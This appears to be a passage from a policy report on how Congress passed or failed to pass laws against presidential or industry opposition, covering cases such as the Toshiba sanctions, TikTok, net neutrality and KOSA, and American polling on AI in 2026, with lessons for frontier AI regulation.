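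Industry's consent mattered less. Carmakers and chemical companies were still objecting when they lost, and only the airlines had clearly come to want what Congress was offering. The winners did not always have a finished proposal ready, although Kingdon's theory would suggest they did. Muskie's subcommittee worked out the strictest parts of its bill during 1970, after the alarm had begun. It already had seven years' experience of writing weaker air pollution laws and watching them fail.

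Public alarm seems to have mainly affected how strict the rules were. Without it, Congress would probably still have renewed the air pollution law in 1970 and Superfund in 1986, but with a weaker deadline for car emissions and a narrower duty to disclose. Supporters of binding rules on frontier AI would have more trouble finding a law to strengthen this way, because Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that could expire. They would have to attach their rules to another bill that has a deadline, such as the NDAA.

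## Historical cases of security hawks against the White House

Security hawks can put pressure on a president without first alarming the public. They sit on the defence and intelligence committees, hear classified briefings, and can attach their proposals to the annual NDAA. They fought the White House over the Japanese manufacturer Toshiba in 1987, the port operator Dubai Ports World in 2006 and the Chinese phone maker ZTE in 2018. In 2024 they helped pass a law against TikTok, which the next president declined to enforce for a year. All four targets were foreign. Hawks also tried to control encryption made by American companies in the 1990s, but failed despite having the White House's support.

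### Toshiba, Fairchild and the 1988 trade law

Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms firm, secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines and computer equipment in 1983 and 1984 that helped it build quieter submarines. The United States and its allies had agreed not to sell such technology to the Soviet bloc. The story reached the American press in 1987, when Congress was already angry about Japan's trade surplus and was writing a large trade bill. The Senate voted 92–5 for an amendment by Jake Garn, a Utah Republican, to ban most Toshiba imports, according to the Christian Science Monitor.

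President Reagan's administration opposed the sanctions, arguing in a September 1987 statement that the real problem was weak export controls in allied countries, which those governments were already fixing (Reagan Library, 1987). This was reasonable, since Japan had promised to double its export control staff and increase criminal penalties. But Japan's trade minister made those promises on an emergency trip to Washington after the Senate had voted for sanctions (*Toshiba Sale 'Criminal,' Japanese Says*, Los Angeles Times, 1987). The threat of sanctions probably helped the administration get the reforms it then cited in opposing them.

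Intelligence officers prolonged the dispute. In August 1987 they told the White House they had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself, and not just its subsidiary, had passed microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe. An analyst involved recalled in the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* (1990) that a senior White House official had played down the need to brief Congress, which was supposedly getting bored with the subject. The CIA gave the same briefing to everyone who asked, so members of Congress knew as much as the White House and used the information against it. The secrets therefore helped the executive's opponents as well, whereas theorists of securitization expect the executive to benefit from controlling secrets. This happened only because the agency kept briefing Congress while senior officials pressed it to revise its findings.

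Lobbyists were more successful than the White House at weakening the sanctions. Toshiba paid one law firm $4.3 million for a year's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. IBM and AT&T also lobbied against the sanctions because they needed Toshiba's components, and American distributors warned that 100,000 jobs would be lost. Congress eventually barred Toshiba only from federal contracts, which were worth about $100 million a year. The newspaper put Toshiba's American sales at $10 billion, so the penalty covered about 1% of the parent company's American business, before exemptions.

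The second dispute, over the chipmaker Fairchild, divided the administration itself. In October 1986 the Japanese computer company Fujitsu agreed to buy 80% of Fairchild, a struggling California firm whose former employees had founded many Silicon Valley companies. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the sale. The Treasury, the State Department and most of the administration's economists defended its policy of welcoming foreign investment.

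The security case against the sale was mixed. Fairchild did no classified work, and a French-controlled company already owned it. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, relied on Cray supercomputers, and Cray bought an essential type of chip from both Fairchild and Fujitsu. The agency worried that Fujitsu, which also made supercomputers, might withhold the best chips from Cray after the sale.

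The government had no clear legal power to stop the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987), but the parties abandoned it in March 1987, blaming the political controversy. National Semiconductor was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, a company that profits from a restriction others support on principle. Its chief executive had publicly objected to the sale, and the company then bought Fairchild for about half of Fujitsu's offer, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) reported.

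Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, wanted to give the president a clear power to block foreign takeovers without declaring a national emergency. Even Baldrige thought his bill was too broad, accusing Exon of "trying to kill a gnat with a blunderbuss". Treasury Secretary James Baker hinted at a veto, and Reagan later threatened to veto the whole trade bill over the provision, according to the Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006). Congress changed the provision in response. The table compares early versions of both measures with the 1988 law.

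| Issue | Early version | 1988 law |
|---|---|---|
| Toshiba | Ban on most imports for two to five years | Three-year import ban on Toshiba Machine only; no federal contracts for the parent for three years |
| Reasons to block a foreign investment | National security, "essential commerce" and economic welfare | National security |
| Deals covered | Takeovers, joint ventures and licensing | Mergers, acquisitions and takeovers |
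| Investigations | Required if any agency head asked | At the president's discretion |

Reagan vetoed the first version of the trade bill in May 1988. The House voted 308–113 to override him, according to the roll-call archive Voteview (1988), but the Senate's 61–37 vote was five short of two-thirds. *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment* (Jackson, 2013) attributes the veto partly to the phrase "essential commerce". That seems doubtful, because the message in the White House's *Veto of H.R. 3* (1988) mentions neither foreign takeovers nor Toshiba. Reagan objected mainly to a rule requiring companies to give workers advance notice of plant closings. The Los Angeles Times' *Trade Bill Vetoed* reported that his spokesman indicated he would probably sign the bill if Congress removed that rule and another on Alaskan oil.

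Congress removed the plant-closing rule from the trade bill and passed the bill again by more than two-thirds in both chambers. Reagan signed it in August. Congress also passed the plant-closing rule as a separate bill, by 72–23 in the Senate and 286–136 in the House. With an election coming, Reagan let that bill become law without his signature. The strictest new duty on American employers in this episode came from unions and their allies, not from security hawks.

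Reagan still controlled how the new powers worked. In *Executive Order 12661* (Reagan, 1988), he gave the job of reviewing takeovers to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a panel of agencies chaired by the Treasury, which had opposed Exon's bill. President Gerald Ford had created CFIUS in 1975 to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", according to a Treasury memorandum quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*. By 1991 the panel had reviewed more than 500 deals under the new law and recommended blocking one. That figure understates its influence, because companies can change or abandon a deal before the panel decides.

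The import ban was also slow to start. Four months after Reagan signed it, Toshiba Machine was still shipping machinery to the United States because the White House had not issued the regulations that customs officers needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Still Exports to U.S. Despite Ban* (1988). Officials said they planned to publish the rules for the whole trade law, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, together. The order took effect on 28 December.

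### Dubai Ports World

In early 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai in the United Arab Emirates, was buying the British firm P&O, which ran cargo operations at six American ports. CFIUS had approved the purchase without the longer investigation that some senators believed the law required. Leaders of both parties in Congress objected, including the Senate's Republican leader, Bill Frist.

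President George W. Bush had not vetoed a bill in five years, but on 21 February he promised to veto any bill that would stop the purchase. In the White House's *Roundtable Interview of the President by the Press Pool* (2006), he asked why a Middle Eastern company should face a different standard from a British one. He also said that security officials had reviewed the company and were satisfied.

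The public disagreed with President Bush about the sale. *Americans Opposed to Ports Sale to Dubai* (Moore, 2006) reported a Gallup poll in which 66% opposed it and 17% favoured it. Republicans opposed it by 53% to 27%. People who followed the news very closely were much more likely than others to be strongly opposed. The Pew Research Center found that 41% followed the story very closely, compared with 11% for a Chinese company's attempt to buy the oil firm Unocal the year before.

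On 8 March the House Appropriations Committee voted 62–2 to block the deal. Its Republican chairman, Jerry Lewis, attached the measure to a bill with $68 billion for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and $19 billion for recovery from Hurricane Katrina. The Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Votes to Block Takeover of Port Facilities* noted that this could force Bush to choose between the ports deal and war funding. Republican leaders in the Senate were still resisting a vote when the company announced on 9 March that it would give up the American operations, which it later sold to a unit of the insurer AIG.

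A week later, the House still voted 377–38 to keep the measure, as JURIST's *House supports blocking Dubai ports deal in symbolic vote after sell-off* (2006) reported. That was 100 more votes than an override would have needed. But by then members could vote against the deal without further harming relations with Dubai, so the margin probably exaggerates how many would have defied Bush earlier. The committee vote is better evidence because 62 members backed the measure while Bush's veto threat was still in force.

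Of these cases, Dubai Ports World best fits the idea that worried voters and security hawks can together defeat a White House that opposes them. They won less than three weeks after the veto threat. The case was also about as easy as such a coalition could hope for, because the target was a foreign state-owned company, no large American industry depended on it, and the September 11 attacks were less than five years old. Members of Congress still gained little. Pew found that 58% of Americans thought Congress had acted appropriately, but the ratings of both parties' leaders in Congress did not improve.

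Reforming the law on foreign investment took another sixteen months. In 2007 the House passed its bill 423–0, the Senate passed its own version without a recorded vote, and the House accepted that version 370–45. Bush signed it in July. The law required closer scrutiny of buyers owned by foreign governments and more reports to Congress, but left the decision to block a deal with the president. Jackson notes that Bush, when putting the law into effect in January 2008, reserved the right to withhold information from Congress if disclosure would interfere with his constitutional powers. In 2012 President Barack Obama used the law to block a Chinese purchase of an American energy firm.

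### ZTE

In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about punishing the employees responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. The company depended on American chips and software, and within a month it had stopped most of its operations.

Trump then intervened to save ZTE. On 13 May 2018 he tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get the company back into business, explaining, "Too many jobs in China lost". In June his administration agreed to lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted American compliance monitors. These terms were severe, and the administration could argue that a supervised ZTE was more useful than a bankrupt one, but hawks in both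 parties thought Trump was trading away a security penalty during trade talks with China.

Tom Cotton, the Republican senator from Arkansas, joined Democrats including Chris Van Hollen and Chuck Schumer in proposing to restore the ban. They got the proposal into the Senate's version of the NDAA, which passed 85–10 on 18 June. The margin was enough to override a veto, but the vote was on a defence bill of more than $700 billion, which few senators would have opposed to save ZTE. The House's version had no such provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to settle the difference.

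That gave the administration a chance to get the provision removed. Trump met Republican lawmakers to argue against it, and Commerce lifted the ban on 13 July, before the negotiators had finished. The negotiators then dropped the provision, so Trump did not have to veto the bill. Marco Rubio, then a senator from Florida, voted against the final bill in protest, but most of the other hawks accepted it. Attaching the ZTE measure to a must-pass bill had protected it on the Senate floor, but also made it easy to trade away, because its supporters wanted the rest of the bill too.

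The final act, which Trump signed in August, still contained much that hawks wanted:

- It barred federal agencies from buying telecoms equipment made by Huawei or ZTE, and later from hiring contractors that used it.
- It gave export controls on commercial technology a permanent legal basis, in place of the emergency powers presidents had relied on since 2001. This became the basis for later controls on AI chips and AI models.
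- It extended CFIUS reviews to some investments that gave a foreigner no control over a company, if the company worked on critical technology or held sensitive personal data. It also covered property near military bases, as the Congressional Research Service describes.

Trump supported the change to investment reviews and did not seriously resist the other two. Hawks could therefore pass lasting laws on China under a president who was also tough on China, but they could not reverse a particular decision he cared about. The export law also required the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed controls but left it much discretion over which to choose. Years later, members of Congress were complaining that it had identified so few.

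### TikTok

The video app TikTok had about 170 million American users in 2024 and belonged to ByteDance, a Chinese company. Hawks feared that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or change what they saw. Trump tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but courts stopped him. In March 2024, while running for president, he publicly opposed a ban because he thought it would help Facebook.

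The bill required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. On the day a House committee considered it, TikTok urged its users to call their representatives, and they flooded offices with calls. The committee, which had also received a classified briefing, approved the bill 50–0. The calls apparently changed no votes, although a few messages had done so in the experiments in New Hampshire and Michigan.

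The House passed the TikTok bill 352–65 on 13 March. The Senate seemed in no hurry to act, so House leaders gave ByteDance more time to sell TikTok and added the bill to a package with aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan. The package passed the House 360–58 and the Senate 79–18, and President Joe Biden, who supported the TikTok bill, signed it on 24 April. The public did not drive this legislation. In Pew surveys, support for a ban fell from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024.

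On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. It took effect two days later, and TikTok briefly shut down in the United States. Trump took office the next day and ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. He issued four more orders during 2025, each extending the delay. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that a sale was well advanced and backed by binding agreements, which Trump had not done.

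The law's penalties fell on American companies. An app store or hosting firm could owe $5,000 for each user it helped reach TikTok, or $850 billion for 170 million users. Apple and Google therefore kept the app out of their stores until February, when they received written assurances from Attorney General Pam Bondi. A promise not to sue would not have fully protected them, since the government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty and another president would take office in January 2029. Bondi also declared in the letters that the government was permanently giving up its claims, though some legal scholars doubted that she had the power to do this.

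Nobody outside the executive branch could easily force Trump to enforce the law. Only the attorney general could enforce it, whereas Muskie's 1970 air pollution law allowed citizens to sue. Although Congress had passed the law by a large majority, its members generally can't sue just because a president ignores a law they voted for. They could have cut funding or held up nominations, but Republicans controlled both chambers and few wanted to confront him.

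In September 2025 Trump declared that a proposed sale of TikTok's American business satisfied the law, and the sale closed in January 2026. The cloud computing company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX each took 15% of a new American joint venture, while ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit. The venture licensed ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and agreed to retrain it on American data. The law prohibits cooperation with ByteDance on running that algorithm, and Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had raised concerns about a licence. But the law let the president decide whether a sale met its requirements.

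Without the law, ByteDance would have had little reason to sell most of its American business, but Trump decided when the sale happened and on what terms. A president could have similar control over a frontier AI law if only the attorney general could enforce it. A developer that skipped a compulsory safety test might still worry that the next administration would enforce the law, but it would have much less to fear than Congress intended.

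### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, cheap software began to give ordinary people encryption that the NSA and the FBI might not be able to break. The security hawks in this dispute worked in those agencies and on the House's defence and intelligence committees, and President Bill Clinton's administration largely agreed with them.

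In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. Using the chip would be voluntary. In a 1994 poll for Time and CNN, 80% of Americans opposed it after hearing it described. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption without giving the government access to the key. Few people bought Clipper devices.

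The administration had a stronger tool in export controls. The government classified strong encryption as a weapon, and companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The export limit also weakened some products sold in the United States, because software companies disliked making a separate, stronger version for Americans.

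Software companies and civil-liberties groups jointly opposed the controls. The companies argued that foreign rivals would sell strong encryption anyway, so the controls would reduce American sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Civil-liberties groups objected to surveillance, and some helped the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argue in court that publishing encryption code was a form of speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with him, though the full court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

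Hawks could still stop a bill, as they did in 1997 with a House proposal to relax export controls on encryption. The National Security Committee voted 45–1 to tighten the controls instead. The Intelligence Committee added a requirement that encryption sold inside the United States include a way for investigators to decrypt data, which would have directly regulated how American companies designed their products. The Commerce Committee rejected a similar requirement 35–16, and the bill never reached the floor.

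By 1999 a new version of the bill had more than 250 sponsors in the House, a clear majority but short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto. That September the administration announced that it would drop most of the limits, and new rules followed in January 2000. It was under pressure from the bill, the court case, better foreign products, and probably Vice President Al Gore's need for support from Silicon Valley in the coming election. This executive shift towards deregulation lasted. After the September 11 attacks Senator Judd Gregg called for government access to encrypted messages again, but he soon gave up.

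The FBI did win one related fight when a 1994 law required phone companies to build their networks so that investigators could tap them. But the president supported the law, it authorised $500 million to help pay for the changes, and it exempted internet services.

### Foreign targets and American companies

None of the five disputes produced a safety rule for the products of American technology companies. The Huawei and ZTE ban affects American contractors, and the TikTok law threatened American app stores with enormous fines, but both laws regulate dealings with foreign companies. The proposal to control how American firms designed encryption failed, even with support from the FBI and the House Intelligence Committee.

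Hawks seem to do better when fewer American businesses stand to lose. Hardly any depended on Dubai Ports World, and Congress forced it out within weeks. IBM and AT&T needed Toshiba's components, and Congress cut the sanctions to a small fraction of the original ban. On encryption, much of the American software industry opposed the hawks. Five cases can't establish a rule, and ZTE is a weaker example because Trump's trade talks mattered at least as much as its American suppliers. But the pattern would help explain why hawks have found it easier to restrict foreigners.

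Compulsory tests for frontier models would resemble the encryption controls in that American companies would bear the cost and could warn that foreign rivals would not. But encryption mostly protected its users, including American banks and businesses, so hawks were asking the country to give up some security to gain security elsewhere. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires no such trade-off, though it might delay useful models. Hawks might have the best chance with a rule requiring developers to guard their model weights against theft. It would put a duty on American companies, but senators could defend it as a way to keep American technology from China.

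## Cases where public concern produced no federal law

Campaigns that fail in committee are easier to forget than the 1970 clean air law or the defeat of Dubai Ports World, so anyone who studies only the memorable cases will overestimate the effect of public pressure. Suppose activists run 100 campaigns for new rules on an industry, and 90 of them have at least 70% support in the polls. If ten of those popular campaigns end in a federal law and all the others fail, the success rate for popular campaigns is 11%. Someone who studied only the ten successes would find that all of them were popular, and could wrongly conclude that popular campaigns usually succeed.

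This section covers only cases that produced no federal law, which introduces selection bias. That bias probably matters a lot, since Gilens and Page found that the federal government adopted fewer than half of the changes that about 80% of the public wanted. Four campaigns since 2012 came close enough to passing a law that there is a good record of where they stopped.

### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all lawful traffic alike and forbid them to charge websites for faster delivery. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted such rules in 2015. In December 2017 its Republican majority, led by Ajit Pai, Trump's choice as chairman, repealed them, arguing that they burdened investment and innovation.

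Just before the FCC repealed net neutrality, 83% of registered voters opposed the repeal, including 75% of Republicans, according to *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality*, by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. By March 2018, opposition had risen to 86% overall and 82% among Republicans, according to the group's *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists* (2018). Respondents had read the strongest arguments from both sides. The FCC's main new argument was that another agency would police the providers. About half of respondents found it convincing, but most of those people still opposed the repeal.

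The FCC's request for comments was a much worse guide to public opinion. Arbel (2021) reported in *New York Attorney General* that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. A broadband industry group spent $4.2 million generating more than 8.5 million of the fakes, although investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. On the other side, one 19-year-old in California submitted 7.7 million fake comments. Congress also received half a million fake letters, and legislators who expect fakes have a reason to ignore real letters.

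Supporters of the old rules then used the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency decision by a simple majority in each chamber. Any 30 senators can force such a vote in the Senate without the majority leader's consent, as Chuck Schumer explained in the Congressional Record (2018). On 16 May 2018 the Senate voted 52–47 to restore net neutrality, with three Republicans joining every Democrat.

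The House has no such shortcut. Because the Speaker opposed the resolution, its sponsors needed a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if 218 members sign. They got 182 signatures, only one from a Republican, according to Wyrich (2018), in *Congress’ net neutrality CRA is over—but advocates plan to move forward*. That Republican, Mike Coffman of Colorado, lost his seat in November. Late in the campaign, Gizmodo counted 17 Democrats who had not signed, all of whom had received significant contributions from internet providers. Even with all 17, the petition would have failed. If the resolution had passed the House, Trump could have vetoed it, and it had far too few Senate votes for an override.

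Voters took an interest in net neutrality. When Pennsylvania and Nebraska held primaries in May 2018, it was the second most searched political topic, after health care, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018). But searching for an issue takes much less commitment than changing a vote over it. After winning the House, Democrats passed a bill there in April 2019 to restore the rules, but the Republican Senate leader refused to take it up.

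The states were more successful. California, Washington and New York adopted their own net neutrality rules, and an appeals court upheld California's in 2022. The FCC had made this easier by classifying broadband as a service it could barely regulate. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) describes court decisions under which an agency can't preempt state rules where it has no authority to regulate. The FCC restored the federal rules in April 2024, but another court struck them down in January 2025, so only the state rules remained.

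The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks remain after Congress’s deregulatory net neutrality choice is affirmed* criticizes these states for imposing regulation that Congress deliberately avoided. Supporters of the repeal can also point out that large providers did not start blocking websites after the federal rules ended. State laws and bad publicity may have restrained them, but the outcome was milder than many campaigners had predicted.

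### Data privacy

In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee voted 53–2 for the American Data Privacy and Protection Act. The bill would have limited the personal data companies could collect and let people see, correct and delete what companies held about them. President Biden favoured federal privacy legislation, and in a 2023 Pew survey 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of how companies use customers' data.

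The bill would also have preempted most state privacy laws, including much of California's. Republicans and many companies wanted a single national standard, and in return they accepted a limited right for individuals to sue. Both of the committee's no votes came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, objected that the bill did not guarantee the protections her state already had, and she never brought it to the floor. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought the bill's enforcement provisions were too weak.

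Senator Maria Cantwell helped write a new version of the federal privacy bill in 2024, but House Republican leaders disliked it and the House Energy and Commerce Committee cancelled its vote. By 2025, about twenty states had passed comprehensive privacy laws. Each state law gives more members of Congress a reason to oppose a federal bill that would override it, and California's frontier AI law could create the same obstacle to a national AI standard.

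### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

In 2012 the demand for regulation came from security officials, who feared that hackers could shut down power grids or water systems, most of which private companies ran. Senators Joe Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, proposed compulsory security standards for the most important of these systems. President Obama, the director of the NSA and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all argued publicly for the bill.

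The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, and so did John McCain, one of the Senate's best-known hawks, who preferred to help companies and the government share information about attacks. The sponsors made the bill's security standards voluntary, but the Chamber expected them to become compulsory in practice. In August the bill got 52 votes to 46, eight short of the 60 needed to end debate. A second attempt after the November election got 51 votes.

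Obama then ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework, and in 2015 Congress passed the information-sharing law that industry wanted. In 2021 a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the East Coast's fuel. The year after this focusing event, Congress used a must-pass spending bill to impose the first duty, which required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks but not to meet the security standards officials had sought ten years earlier.

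This failure counts against the idea that hawks will support regulation once the experts they trust ask for it. McCain agreed that the threat was real but disagreed about the remedy. A senator could similarly accept every warning about frontier AI and still oppose compulsory tests.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

The closest recent parallel to a frontier AI law is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), because it would put a broad new duty on large American technology companies. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced it in 2022, after a former Facebook employee leaked internal research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Its "duty of care" would require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety in minors. Parents whose children had died lobbied for it in person.

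The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91–3 on 30 July 2024, and President Biden wanted to sign it. A House committee approved an amended version that September, but Speaker Mike Johnson, who said he was concerned about free speech, did not bring it to the floor before the Congress ended. Meta and industry groups had lobbied against the bill, though Microsoft, Snap and X had endorsed it. The Senate margin may exaggerate how strongly senators supported the bill, since they could vote for children's safety while expecting the House to stop or weaken it.

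In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, 267–117. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on threats of violence, sexual exploitation and drug sales, and give parents new controls, including over AI chatbots. But MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Unveil Revised Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reported that the bill left out the duty of care and that Blumenthal called it "dead in the Senate". To win Democratic votes, its sponsor had agreed to let states keep stricter laws, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). One law professor warned that companies could still use the weak federal standard to defend themselves in court. Free-speech groups thought even this standard gave the government too much power over how people communicate online.

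The White House was negotiating to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and other online safety measures in exchange for preemption of state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Public worry about children could therefore have helped the administration remove state rules on AI developers.

In August a Senate committee approved KOSA unanimously (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Members of both chambers treated the duty of care as a red line (Roll Call, 2026, *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck*). By November advocates were looking to the NDAA, but the Senate's draft contained a separate measure that would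 make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). KOSA was still not law at the start of December 2026, more than two years after 91 senators had voted for it.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Another online safety bill, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, passed much more easily. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not act before the Congress ended. The Senate passed it again in February 2025. Melania Trump campaigned for it, and the president asked for it in his March address to Congress. The House approved it 409–2 in April, and the president signed it in May.

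The president's backing probably explains the speed, but the bill was also easier to support. Meta, Google and other large companies endorsed it, and they would have to remove particular images but not redesign their products. It also did not replace stricter state laws. A related bill, which would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate in January 2026, and Paris Hilton was still urging the House to take it up that November, according to Mollenkamp. The House had not voted on it, despite broad sympathy for deepfake victims.

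### Why popular bills stop

Organised companies opposed all four of the failed measures, but carmakers and chemical companies also opposed laws that passed. Industry opposition seems to matter most when companies need to persuade only a few people. Speakers of both parties kept net neutrality, data privacy and KOSA off the House floor, which spared their members a vote against something popular. In 2012 a Senate minority had the same power to block legislation.

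Federal preemption of state laws divides people who want regulation. On privacy, supporters of a national law fought defenders of California's law. House leaders reduced this conflict on the KIDS Act by allowing stricter state laws, but that also gave companies less reason to want a federal law.

Net neutrality is the clearest example of high support with low salience among the voters who mattered. Although 82% of Republicans opposed the repeal, only one House Republican signed the petition. Grieving parents made KOSA harder to ignore, and senators responded, but House leaders still had no deadline for passing a bill. None of the four bills had a deadline like the expiry of the air pollution law in 1970. A must-pass bill can provide a deadline, but negotiators still dropped the ZTE ban from the NDAA.

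### The historical cases together

In the table, "mixed" describes a president who accepted a bill's main purpose but resisted part of it.

| Case | President's position | Trigger | Coalition | Vehicle | Outcome | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1970 | Mixed | Pollution, oil spill | Environmentalists, both parties | Renewal of expiring law | Statute | Delayed, then largely met |
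| Supersonic airliner, 1970–71 | Hostile | Noise, cost, environment | Environmentalists, Democrats, some Republicans | Annual funding | Funding ended | Lasted |
| Nuclear freeze, 1982–83 | Hostile | Arms build-up | Mass movement, mostly Democrats | Non-binding resolution | No law | May have aided 1987 treaty |
| Chemical disclosure, 1985–86 | Mixed | Bhopal, West Virginia leak | Environmentalists, narrow House majority | Superfund renewal | Statute | Relaxed 2006, restored 2009 |
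| Foreign takeovers, 1986–88 | Hostile to early version | Fairchild sale | Hawks, rival chipmaker | Trade bill | Narrower statute | Lasted, later strengthened |
| Toshiba sanctions, 1987–88 | Hostile | Sales to Soviet Union | Hawks, critics of Japanese trade | Trade bill | Much weaker statute | Three-year limit |
| Notice of plant closings, 1988 | Hostile | Layoffs | Unions, Democrats, some Republicans | Trade bill, then own bill | Statute | Lasted |
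| Encryption controls, 1993–2000 | Supportive until 1999 | Police and spy agencies' warnings | Agencies, House hawks | Export rules, House bills | Most controls dropped | Deregulation lasted |
| Airport screeners, 2001 | Mixed | September 11 attacks | Both parties, airlines | Own bill | Statute | Outlasted three-year minimum |
| Dubai Ports World, 2006 | Hostile | Foreign purchase | Public, hawks, both parties | War funding bill | Company withdrew | Lasted |
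| Cybersecurity Act, 2012 | Supportive | Officials' warnings | Security officials, mostly Democrats | Own bill | No law | Reporting duty in 2022 |
| Net neutrality, 2017–18 | Hostile | FCC repeal | Public, Democrats, few Republicans | Review resolution | No federal law | State laws survived |
| ZTE, 2018 | Hostile | Ban lifted | Hawks in both parties | NDAA | Ban not restored | Federal purchasing ban lasted |
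| Data privacy, 2022 | Supportive | Data collection | Committee members of both parties | Own bill | No law | State laws spread |
| TikTok, 2024 | Supportive; successor hostile | Chinese ownership | Hawks in both parties | Foreign aid package | Statute | Unenforced for a year, then sale |
| KOSA, 2022–26 | Supportive in 2024 | Facebook leak, children's deaths | Parents, nearly all senators | Own bill | No law by December 2026 | None yet |
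| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Supportive | Sexual deepfakes | Victims, both parties, large platforms | Own bill | Statute | Too early to judge |

These 17 cases would give a misleading estimate of a coalition's odds of success. Coalitions got at least part of what they wanted in five of the eight fights with a hostile president, but in only two of the six where the president was supportive at first. This is because laws that presidents support routinely pass without becoming famous fights, and nearly all of them are missing from the table, not because presidential opposition helps a bill. Three of the five wins also came from the same dispute over the 1988 trade bill, so they are not really independent.

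Even a few cases can disprove a claim that something never happens. For example, the plant-closing law of 1988 disproves the claim that Congress can't put a new duty on American employers when the president objects.

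## Polls and election results on AI in 2026

The polls on net neutrality did little to move House Republicans. Polls in favour of AI rules would matter more if voters had also begun to choose candidates based on the issue. The midterm elections of November 2026 were a national test of whether they had. Data centres, where companies train and run AI models, became one of the campaign's most discussed subjects, and Democrats won both chambers of Congress.

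### What Americans want from AI policy

In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

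*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half felt the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with countries such as China. The public therefore seems to care less about competition with China, the security hawks' main argument, than about jobs and human control.

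But people could call all of these goals important, so the ratings don't show what they would give up. Gallup made people choose in a spring 2025 survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development.

People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting it to stop. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and another 27% preferred a pause. Republican legislators have to consider these voters, who made up a quarter of the electorate and almost all voted Republican, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). But even the more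 popular answer assumed that Congress would write rules, so it offers little support for the deregulatory stance.

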